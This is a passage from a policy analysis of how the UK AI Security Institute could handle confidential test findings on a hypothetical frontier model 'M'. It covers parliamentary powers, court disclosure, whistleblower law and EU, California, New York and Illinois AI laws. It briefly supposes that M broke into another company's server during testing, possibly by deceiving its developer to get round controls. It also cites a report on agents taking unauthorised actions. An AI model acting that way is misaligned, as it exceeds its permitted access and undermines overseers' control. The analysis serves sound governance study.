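The CMA can treat information as confidential if it thinks disclosure would be against the public interest, but its procedure does little to help it recognise dangerous details. Section 116 of the Online Safety Act is a better model. Ofcom may not disclose information from the intelligence services without their consent, and must "remove or obscure" it before publishing a report. Parliament could give the National Cyber Security Centre a similar veto over publishing attack techniques, whoever discovered them. The veto should be limited to technical detail so that the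 government cannot use it to hide a total that is merely embarrassing.

A reviewer also has to consider documents together. One paper might name the type of controller and another might describe the method of attack without naming the target. Each would be fairly harmless alone, but a reader with both would have most of the information in the log.

### A public summary and a restricted annex for M

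AISI could publish a summary of two or three pages on launch day. In outline, it would contain:

1. Scope: M's name, the weeks in which AISI tested it, how long the testers spent on the exercises, and the fact that the filters were off.
2. Result: M completed 37 of AISI's 50 hacking exercises. If the developer has published its own figure of 22, the summary would compare the two and include the developer's explanation for the difference.
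3. Safeguards: how often the filters failed in separate tests, with none of the settings.
4. Warning: M can break into some industrial controllers. AISI has told the organisations that need to act.
5. Incident: during testing by the developer, M reached a server belonging to another company. This entry would wait until somebody had closed the hole, and would not name the owner.
6. Omissions: the kinds of information that AISI has withheld, the reason for each, and the event that will make it reconsider.

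The annex should be a set of separate documents, because no recipient needs all of it. The manufacturer would get the log of the attack on its controller. The water companies would get a list of affected products and temporary protections, but not the commands. The National Cyber Security Centre would get the full log and enough of the exercise to repeat it. The server's owner would get the part of the incident report about its machine. None of them would get the filter settings. Each document would name its recipient and set out the limits on onward disclosure and when they end. AISI would still need consent or another lawful basis for each recipient, but it could send any of the documents before launch day.

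The summary could still reveal information by what it leaves out. If AISI reported for every other model that its tests had found no serious biological risk, but left biology out of its report on M, readers would infer that the tests on M had found one. As with refusals to confirm or deny, AISI would have to treat every model alike, using the same headings in each report and the same uninformative sentence on any subject where an answer could be dangerous.

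## Parliament, courts and whistleblowers

AISI could publish a careful summary of M and keep the rest of the file confidential, but MPs could still demand the file, a judge could order AISI to produce it, or one of the testers could pass part of it to someone outside.

### What select committees can demand

Select committees are small cross-party groups of MPs, most of which follow the work of one government department. Standing Order 152, a rule of the House of Commons, gives the departmental committees the power to send for "persons, papers and records". They usually ask informally first, and can issue a formal order if somebody refuses. A person who disobeys the order may be in contempt of Parliament, but the punishment is mostly embarrassment, as the Commons last fined somebody in 1666. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee investigating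 false news. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and three months later he became the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

A parliamentary committee's order to produce documents works better on somebody who is in the UK. In November 2018 Ted Kramer, whose American software company was suing Facebook, came to London on business. A Commons committee made him hand over internal Facebook documents that he had obtained through the lawsuit, although a Californian court had sealed them. The committee published many of them the next month.

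In 2026 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a partly redacted report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A committee of MPs chaired by Liam Byrne asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to give MPs the full report, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

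Government departments have some protection too, because by long-standing practice a committee can't order a department headed by a Secretary of State to hand over papers. The whole House has to request them through a motion called a humble address. Governments accept that these motions bind them, but they don't always comply. In December 2018 the Commons found ministers in contempt for withholding legal advice on the Brexit deal, and the government published it the next day. MPs would probably need a humble address to get M's file from AISI, whereas a committee could send an order straight to a statutory regulator. MPs could therefore get papers more easily from an AI regulator than they can from AISI now.

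Parliamentary privilege protects MPs once they have the information. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents the courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, and the Parliamentary Papers Act 1840 bars civil and criminal proceedings over documents published by order of either House. M's developer could not get an injunction to stop a committee printing M's filter settings, and an MP could read them aloud in a debate.

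AISI's staff are civil servants, so they give evidence to committees on behalf of their minister. Under the Cabinet Office's guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules, the minister decides which official attends, and officials don't reveal the advice they gave ministers. They should otherwise be as helpful as possible, and can offer to give sensitive evidence in private. Parliament has never accepted that the rules bind it. A committee could insist on hearing from the person who tested M, but the minister could attend instead.

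### The report on RBS

The best-known committee dispute over a statutory bar on disclosure concerned the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Its Global Restructuring Group dealt with business customers in financial trouble, and many complained that it had made their problems worse. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had the consultancy Promontory investigate, under a power to commission reports from outside experts. Promontory finished in 2016, but section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act stopped the FCA from publishing the report without consent.

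The FCA published a short summary that November and a longer one in October 2017. Readers couldn't tell whether the summaries were fair, so the FCA also gave the full report to two barristers advising the Treasury Committee. The compromise was reasonable, and a similar one would suit AISI, but it didn't satisfy the MPs for long.

On 7 February 2018 Nicky Morgan, who chaired the committee, gave the FCA until 16 February to publish the full report or hand it over. Andrew Bailey, the FCA's chief executive, replied two days later in a published letter (FCA, 2018). He said that the FCA still needed consent under section 348 from people other than RBS and Promontory, and that the law entitled anyone the report criticised to a fair chance to respond before publication. He thought it "highly unlikely" that the FCA could meet both requirements in a week.

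Bailey did not argue that section 348 prevented the FCA from obeying the committee. He asked Morgan to confirm in writing that she was using the committee's formal power, and said that the FCA would then deliver the report. The confirmation mattered to the FCA's staff because handing over the report voluntarily might have been a crime, while complying with an order of the House was not. Bailey also warned the MPs to think carefully about the precedent they would set by publishing a document that the regulator could not lawfully publish.

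A version of the 361-page report appeared online on 12 February. Jones (2018) reported in *MPs use parliamentary powers to order FCA publication of RBS report* that Morgan had warned that the FCA might be in contempt if it missed the deadline. Chen (2018) reported in *FCA sends RBS report to committee but declines to publish* that the FCA never got all the consents. The FCA therefore sent the report to the committee on 16 February, and the committee published it unredacted four days later.

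The Treasury Committee (2018) also published Morgan's explanation. She called the findings "disgraceful" because the unit had put income for RBS ahead of its customers' health. She said such reports were normally confidential, but the public interest was overwhelming, and after the leak people needed to know that they were reading an authentic copy. Bailey had thought that the people criticised were entitled to respond before publication, but the committee invited anyone mentioned in the report to send in observations afterwards. A regulator that published before hearing from them could expect a lawsuit, whereas nobody could sue the committee.

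Morgan's decision was easy to defend because the misconduct was in the past, customers wanted compensation, and the report was already on the internet. After M's launch, a committee could make nearly as good a case for publishing the developer's score of 22 alongside AISI's 37. It would have no case for publishing the attack log, but no court could stop it. The only safeguards would be the members' judgement and perhaps a private briefing on what the log contained.

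Officials don't always give way as the FCA did. In 2011 HMRC refused to discuss Goldman Sachs's tax settlement with the Public Accounts Committee because of its duty of confidentiality to taxpayers. The committee made HMRC's most senior lawyer give evidence on oath but still didn't get the details from him.

### AISI's appointment with MPs

AISI's first public disagreement with a committee was about scheduling a meeting. In July 2026 Byrne's committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September Byrne (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that nobody had confirmed the request until that week, and that AISI had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. He asked for an answer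 by 15 September and copied in the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

By the middle of the month the committee had called AISI to give evidence on 13 October, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*. De Zoete also wrote to Byrne in September, though it is unclear whether he was answering the complaint. In the passages Kelly quoted, he said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had had access to Mythos 5.1. Ministers refuse to give Parliament a running commentary on models AISI is testing, but the letter gave a committee chair two useful facts about models already released. On 23 September, Narayan welcomed the hearing in a reply to a separate letter from Byrne.

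AISI appeared as planned. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally AISI with senior government officials. The companies therefore had to answer the former employees' claims immediately, and AISI gave evidence after MPs had heard the companies describe their work with it.

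The delay looks more like bad administration than secrecy. But AISI took about two months to offer a date, and with a similar delay, M would launch before a committee could ask about it.

### Directions that Parliament may not see

On 10 February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, asked in the committee on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill whether "somebody, or some mechanism of Parliament" would be able to scrutinise ministers' national security directions even after the government had redacted them. The minister said yes.

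Nine days later the minister sent a letter with a weaker answer. By default, the government would lay copies of directions before Parliament. Where national security prevented this, the government "could" let MPs read them in private reading rooms or brief individual shadow ministers. According to UK Parliament's record of the sitting, Spencer told the committee on 24 February that "will" and "could" were different, and asked how the minister might correct the record. The letter would allow a future government to decide that none of the options was suitable for a particular direction.

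The same debate produced a good idea for AI legislation. Spencer proposed that ministers report to Parliament on the cyber risk from hostile states. If ministers thought that laying a report would harm national security, they would have to tell Parliament that it existed and that they were withholding it. Narayan objected that the report would amount to a list of vulnerabilities that would help attackers. That is a fair reason to keep the contents secret, but it does little to justify hiding the report's existence. The committee rejected Spencer's proposed register of hostile states, on which the reports depended, by eight votes to six.

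Spencer suggested the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) as a way for Parliament to examine documents without publishing them. He was probably thinking of the papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The Commons had demanded them that month, and the government had agreed to send the most sensitive ones to the ISC.

The ISC has nine members, all MPs or peers. The Official Secrets Act binds them for life, much as it binds intelligence officers. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013 the ISC oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and it also examines the intelligence work of some other departments under a memorandum with the Prime Minister. That memorandum wasn't written with AISI in mind, but the Prime Minister and the ISC could extend it to cover AISI without a new Act.

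The ISC could safely read M's attack log and the exercises that drew on intelligence, then tell Parliament whether the government had responded properly. But the Prime Minister can remove passages from its reports if he thinks they would harm the agencies' work, although each report must indicate that something is missing, and he controls when the reports are published. The ISC sent its report on Russia to Downing Street in October 2019, and Parliament didn't receive it until July 2020. A departmental committee could publish faster, so MPs might reasonably want the ISC to handle the log and Byrne's committee to handle the scores.

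### Documents in a lawsuit

If the owner of the server that M broke into sued the developer in the High Court, each side would have to disclose the documents it relied on and those that damaged its own case. These would include the developer's incident report, and confidentiality alone would not exempt it. In *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), employees who alleged discrimination wanted to see confidential reports on their colleagues. The House of Lords held that disclosure depended on whether it was necessary for a fair result, and that a judge could read the documents before deciding.

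A court can also order somebody outside the case to produce a document, but this doesn't help an owner who doesn't know whom to sue. In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973), a drug patent holder knew that somebody was importing copies, and the House of Lords ordered Customs to reveal the importers' names. This kind of order requires that the body holding the names was mixed up in the wrongdoing, however innocently. Customs had let the goods through, whereas AISI only read about M's break-in afterwards, so the owner would probably not get an order against AISI.

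People who receive documents through a lawsuit may generally use them only for that lawsuit. The restriction on a document normally ends once it is read out in open court, unless the judge extends it.

In judicial review, a public body has no automatic duty to hand over its documents, but its duty of candour requires it to explain its decision fully, including the awkward parts. In *Tweed v Parades Commission for Northern Ireland* (2006), the commission had restricted a march after receiving confidential reports from the police and others, and had given the organiser only a summary of them. The House of Lords ordered the commission to show the reports to the judge, who would decide whether the organiser needed to see them.

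If an AI regulator delayed M's launch because a rival's model was safer, the rival's results might come out in this way. Judges use confidentiality rings, like the CMA's, to limit the damage, and anyone who breaks the court's conditions can go to prison for contempt. In *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), a dispute about mobile phone patents, the Court of Appeal accepted that some documents could go only to outside lawyers at an early stage, but thought it would be exceptionally rare to keep important documents from the party itself throughout the trial. At least one employee of M's developer would therefore probably see the rival's results and couldn't forget them afterwards.

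### Evidence that stays secret in court

Public interest immunity allows the government to keep a document out of a case because disclosing it would harm the public. A minister signs a certificate explaining the harm, but the judge decides. The House of Lords settled this in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), where a former trainee policeman sued a superintendent for malicious prosecution and the Home Secretary tried to withhold reports on the trainee. The Lords read the reports and released them. When a claim succeeds, neither side can use the document, so a regulator that kept the log out of court would have to defend its decision on M without it.

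Developers would want this immunity to cover their trade secrets. The closest precedent is *Alfred Crompton Amusement Machines v Customs and Excise Commissioners* (1973), in which Customs had collected information in confidence about the value of a company's machines from its customers and others. The House of Lords held that confidentiality alone was not enough to justify withholding the documents. But it let Customs withhold them because people might stop supplying such information, and because a court should uphold the claim when the arguments are evenly balanced. AISI could also argue that disclosure might stop developers from supplying information, and its argument would be stronger than most public bodies' because developers can stop cooperating.

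Under a closed material procedure, the judge reads the secret evidence and relies on it, but one side never sees it. In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), a claim by former Guantánamo detainees, the Supreme Court refused to create such a procedure for ordinary civil trials, so Parliament created one in the Justice and Security Act 2013. A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, argues for the excluded side but normally can't talk to it about the case after seeing the secret evidence.

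The procedure covers only material whose disclosure would damage national security, so it would apply to AISI's classified exercises but not to M's filter settings, however valuable those settings were. If a regulator stopped M's launch because of the exercises, the developer could lose its legal challenge without learning what its model had done wrong.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended in 1998, makes it unlawful for an employer to sack or mistreat a worker for making a protected disclosure, but it does not authorise anyone to disclose confidential information. Compensation is unlimited, but the worker usually has to lose the job first and then win at a tribunal.

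The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show wrongdoing or danger of a kind listed in the Act. These include crimes, breaches of legal duties, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage and cover-ups. M's ability to break into water controllers would probably count as a danger to health. The gap between the developer's score of 22 and AISI's 37 is harder to fit into these categories. No law forbids a developer from launching a model with a flattering score, so the worker would have to argue that people were in danger.

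The conditions get stricter the further the information travels from the employer.

| Recipient | What else the worker needs |
|---|---|
| The employer | Nothing |
| A prescribed person, meaning a body or person on an official list | A reasonable belief that the matter falls within that person's entry on the list, and that the information is substantially true |
| Anybody else, such as a newspaper | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no motive of personal gain, and a good reason for going outside, such as having already told the employer; the disclosure must also be reasonable |

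The last set of conditions is looser when the wrongdoing is exceptionally serious.

Ministers set out the list of prescribed persons in a 2014 order, since amended. It includes the Health and Safety Executive, the data protection regulator, the FCA and Ofcom, each for its own subjects. AISI is not on the list, and no entry covers the safety of frontier models. An engineer at M's developer who went to AISI would therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who went to a newspaper. He might do better with the Health and Safety Executive, whose entry covers dangers to the public from people's work. MPs are also on the list, but only for subjects in another entry.

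Ministers could add AISI's department to the list of prescribed persons by order, for disclosures about the safety of AI models, without waiting for an AI Act. This is probably the easiest improvement to make. They would have to consider the annual reports that most prescribed persons publish on the disclosures they receive. There are so few developers that a report of one disclosure from one London laboratory would prompt a search for the person who made it.

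### Officials who would commit an offence

An AISI tester can also be a whistleblower, since the Act covers most civil servants. It excludes staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. But a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime. A tester who gave a newspaper the attack log would probably break the Official Secrets Act 1989 and lose his protection. If he gave it only AISI's score, he would probably commit no offence, so he could be protected if he met the strict conditions in the table.

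If Part 9 of the Enterprise Act covered AISI, a tester who revealed a developer's test results without a gateway would commit a crime and lose whistleblower protection, even if the disclosure was to a prescribed person. The criminal penalty that reassures developers would also deter testers from reporting concerns. Parliament could prevent this by including in any AI Act a gateway for disclosures to one or two named bodies.

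In 2011 Osita Mba, an HMRC lawyer, told the National Audit Office and two parliamentary committees that HMRC had let Goldman Sachs off millions of pounds in interest. HMRC staff can go to prison for disclosing taxpayers' information unlawfully. HMRC investigated Mba and obtained his phone records, but did not prosecute him.

Mba went to parliamentary committees, and a tester would be wise to do the same. Parliamentary privilege covers evidence that a committee accepts, and the Commons can treat punishing a witness as contempt. A private letter to an MP is riskier. In 1984 Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, sent documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* to the MP Tam Dalyell. Dalyell passed them to the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, who gave them back to the ministry. Ponting was tried within months under an older secrecy law, and a jury acquitted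 him.

The House of Lords refused to read a public interest defence into the 1989 Act, reasoning that an official could ask for permission to disclose and challenge a refusal in court. Few testers would try that in the five weeks before a launch. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate officials' concerns, but Parliament has enacted neither.

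### Staff of AI companies

People inside the laboratories usually know about a dangerous model before AISI does. According to SCL's summary of the November report, *Guardrails for growth*, the former employees who gave evidence to Byrne's committee questioned the industry's safety culture and described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

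British law voids any contract term that tries to stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so a London engineer could ignore such a term. Financial pressure is harder to remove. An engineer with shares in M's developer would lose money if his warning delayed the launch, even if nobody retaliated against him.

The committee told ministers to create protected channels for whistleblowers and to make incident reporting mandatory. The two proposals support each other. At present a developer may lawfully say nothing about the forty minutes M spent on another company's server, unless some other duty applies, such as reporting a leak of personal data. To be protected, an engineer who reported that the developer had said nothing would have to show a danger or a possible crime. If the law required a report within 24 hours, the engineer would only have to show that the developer had missed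 the deadline.

The Act mostly protects people who work in Britain. It covers an engineer at Google DeepMind's London headquarters but normally not a colleague in California. Parliamentary privilege is similarly limited because it binds British courts but not American ones. A former employee who gave evidence to MPs by video from San Francisco could still be sued there for breach of contract.

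## Secrecy and publication in EU and US state AI laws

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws that divide a file like M's into public and secret parts. M's developer is in California and will probably want customers in all four places. The three American laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's strictest rules start at 10^25 operations. This section assumes that M and its developer exceed all these thresholds.

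### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), investigations, legal proceedings, public and national security, and classified information. Recital 167 gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities and doesn't mention cooperation from companies.

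Article 78 contains no criminal offence, so an official who leaks a secret faces whatever penalty staff rules or national law provide. In other ways it is stricter than Part 9 of the Enterprise Act, because authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 leaves them free to issue warnings, which would help the water companies. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees its protection, but AISI is not a regulator and might not qualify.

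A critique published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 looks balanced but favours secrecy, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The European Commission already has most of that access for frontier models. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission ask for the documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024), the AI Office can test a model itself. The Commission has adopted detailed rules for these tests, which cover the use of independent experts. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model.

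The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would hear about M early, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. But the AI Office is not required to test M before launch. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

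The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law, did not change these provisions in July. It gave the AI Office new powers over products whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that M's developer sells. If the AI Office finds that the provider broke the rules, it must publish its decision, naming the company and any penalty, with regard for confidential information. The company can see the AI Office's file on terms the two sides negotiate, or on terms the AI Office sets if they can't agree, but it can't see internal documents or the AI Office's letters to national authorities.

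### The EU code of practice and access to documents

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on sale. It can redact these documents only where national security law requires. It also reports serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. M's forty minutes on another company's server might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline.

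The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't make them explain each removal. (The Act separately requires a public summary of the data used to train a model.)

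Under the code, developers are supposed to send the AI Office reports from independent outside evaluators, as long as this respects existing confidentiality duties and lets the evaluators control publication. AISI's report on M, including its score of 37, could therefore reach the AI Office unless the testing agreement forbids it.

Anyone who wants the Commission's copy can request it under Regulation 1049/2001, which gives a right of access to documents the EU institutions hold, whoever wrote them. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts have let it presume that whole files from merger and state aid cases are confidential, and it would probably argue for the same presumption here. The PTC Therapeutics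 case showed that it could still choose to assess M's report passage by passage.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets risk thresholds, uses outside testers, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

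By the time it launches M, the developer must also publish a transparency report. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions, and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk roughly means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Lending M to AISI for testing doesn't count as deploying it, so the eight weeks of tests don't trigger this requirement.

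SB 53 asks only for summaries, so the developer could write that M stayed below its threshold for hacking without mentioning the score of 22 out of 50. It is less clear whether the developer could leave out AISI's score of 37. If the developer's framework treats AISI's tests as part of its own assessments, the summary of results should cover them. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that advertised the 22 as proof of safety while knowing about the 37 would risk breaking this rule.

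SB 53 lets a developer redact what is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves the redactions, and the law gives nobody in the state government an express right to read the full text. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but would probably need general investigative powers to see what had been redacted.

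The duty to explain redactions applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the law, so it probably doesn't cover the METR report that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic still gave Byrne's committee its reasons for the redactions.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition of an incident covers only events in which somebody was hurt or a catastrophic risk caused harm. M hurt nobody, so its break-in would count only if M had deceived its developer to get around the controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer might therefore lawfully tell California nothing about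 item 6.

Large developers also send the office confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The state constitution required the legislature to justify this exemption, and the legislature said that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. SB 53 doesn't make it a crime to leak the reports. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

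From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She signed the amendments, which bring the act closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states.

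According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original version of the act let the Attorney General read a developer's safety protocol without redactions, while the public saw a redacted copy. The final text removed this useful check. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting or publication requirements, so it might be able to restore some of that access.

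New York's other differences from California mostly concern incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The office may share reports with "other governmental entities", a wider phrase than California's list, and the shared copies stay exempt from New York's public records law. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own, but New York still requires a copy of each report. The office must publish a list of large developers that have registered with it. The office's yearly report starts in 2028 and can include anything the office thinks relevant to the safety of frontier models.

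New York's exemption for summaries of internal risk mistakenly refers to reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore does not cover them, although New York's ordinary protection for trade secrets would probably cover much of their content.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read these versions on the developer's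 premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework. Since the law allows only necessary redactions, the auditor should also check whether the developer's redactions were necessary. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state, which is entitled only to a version with redactions even if it requests the report. The developer therefore decides what to redact from a report on its own conduct, although the next year's auditor could check whether it redacted too much.

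Illinois's records exemption also contains a drafting error. It covers employees' warnings "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20.

### M's file under the four laws

The table assumes that every provision is in force and that the developer has signed the EU code. The numbers refer to the items in M's file.

| Law | What the developer publishes | What the state receives in confidence | What the state must publish | How redactions are checked | How long records are kept |
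|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of training data; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary (a summary of item 3) | Early notice of M (item 1); the unredacted model report; serious incidents; anything the Commission demands (items 2 and 3, perhaps 4 and 6) | A list of models with systemic risk; decisions against providers of certain AI products | The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, but has no duty to approve it | Developers keep documents for at least ten years under the code; authorities delete data they no longer need |
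| California, SB 53 | The framework; a transparency report at launch (item 1 and a summary of item 3, perhaps item 4) | Critical incidents (item 6 only if M deceived its developer); summaries of risk from internal use | A yearly anonymised report, sent to the legislature and governor | The developer explains them; nobody checks routinely | Developers keep unredacted text for five years |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | A yearly report from 2028; a list of large developers | As in California, unless the office adds rules | As in California |
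| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | As in California | A yearly report from 2029; a list of large developers | An independent auditor sees the unredacted text | Five years; audit reports for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |

None of the laws requires anyone to publish the safeguard settings or the attack log. The US state laws also don't require the developer to send either to the state.

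### Consequences for Britain

Suppose that in the third week of testing the developer marks M's release date and its own results "confidential" in London. Five weeks later, California requires it to publish the date and a summary of the results. A British bar on disclosure could not prevent publication, and Part 9 would stop protecting the information once it was published. The Cabinet Office could then refer anyone who requested that information to the developer's website, because section 21 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a requester can reasonably get elsewhere.

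A harder conflict would arise if Parliament forbade developers, as well as officials, to disclose certain information about AISI's tests. SB 53 allows redactions to comply with federal or state law or to protect US national security, but it doesn't mention foreign law or British national security. If AISI's classified exercises had found a weakness in M, the developer would have to justify redacting it on grounds of public safety or trade secrets. Those grounds would usually cover the exercises, but they might not cover a bare result. A similar problem arises in Illinois, where a developer might have to show auditors AISI's feedback. AISI's agreements should therefore specify what the developer may give to foreign regulators and auditors.

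The developer's confidentiality claims in the UK also need checking against what it publishes elsewhere. For each item it marks confidential, AISI could ask it to list any law that will require publication and the date. This would settle arguments about M's release date, but it wouldn't make the whole file public. As Dey's case suggests, a statement in California that M "did not reach our threshold" doesn't make the figure of 22 public.

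A secrecy rule in one country doesn't automatically apply in another. California's exemption protects the copy of an incident report that its own officials hold, but if the developer sent AISI the same report, British law would decide whether a journalist could see it. Publication in both places could also reveal the identity of a model that one of them had left unnamed. For example, if California described an unnamed model that had deceived its developer and broken into a company's server, and AISI's summary said that model M had reached another company's server in testing, readers would know that California meant M.

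Britain could rely on the foreign laws and pass no publication rules of its own. That would spare developers another set of reports, and British customers can already read Californian transparency reports. But a developer could keep a model out of the EU and still sell it in Britain, and Congress could override SB 53. Developers also write these documents about their own models, and only California's Attorney General could act if one was misleading.

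## Whether confidentiality secures developers' cooperation

AISI's arrangements are based on the assumption that developers let it test unreleased models because it keeps what it learns private. This is clearly true for some information, since no company would lend M to an institute that published filter settings. It is disputed for findings, such as AISI's score of 37 and its opinion of M's safeguards. If developers would stop cooperating once AISI published findings without their consent, then AISI can't learn anything about M before launch unless it keeps them private. If developers would carry on, the findings are being kept from the public for no good reason.

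### The case for secrecy

The candour argument for a firewall between AISI and a regulator also applies to publication. An engineer at M's developer might tell AISI's scientists that a colleague retrained the filters in a hurry, but the company's lawyers will stop him if the remark could appear in a report.

Early access also depends on developers trusting AISI to prevent leaks. A developer that feared a leak could wait until the day before launch to send AISI its model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but a developer can fix those before launch only if AISI has the model early. The attack log should also stay confidential.

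The best argument that cooperation depends on confidentiality is that Britain has so little leverage over developers that it has to accept roughly the terms they offer. Most frontier developers are American, and Britain is a modest part of their market. If AISI annoyed M's developer, the company could launch in Britain last and let AISI buy access like any other customer.

The other arguments justify protecting the engineer's remarks, the release date and the log, each until a particular event. They give AISI little reason to withhold the total of 37 after the launch. The argument about jurisdiction would justify withholding the total too, because it would justify accepting any condition developers imposed.

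### The case for openness

AISI costs taxpayers £66m a year. If MPs can't see its findings, they can't tell whether it tests models well or whether ministers act on the results. Customers lose out too, since a hospital choosing between two rival models can compare only the developers' own figures.

Silence can also mislead, because M's developer could announce at launch that AISI had tested M, and many readers would assume M had passed. When the government renamed AISI in 2025, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* warned that superficial scrutiny could give AI systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. It called for evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

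A tester that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, even if nobody threatens it. A manager at AISI choosing between two accurate sentences about M might pick the milder one, and readers would conclude that M was safer. There is no public evidence that AISI does this. Its August report, which described unauthorised actions by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, suggests that it is willing to embarrass the companies it depends on.

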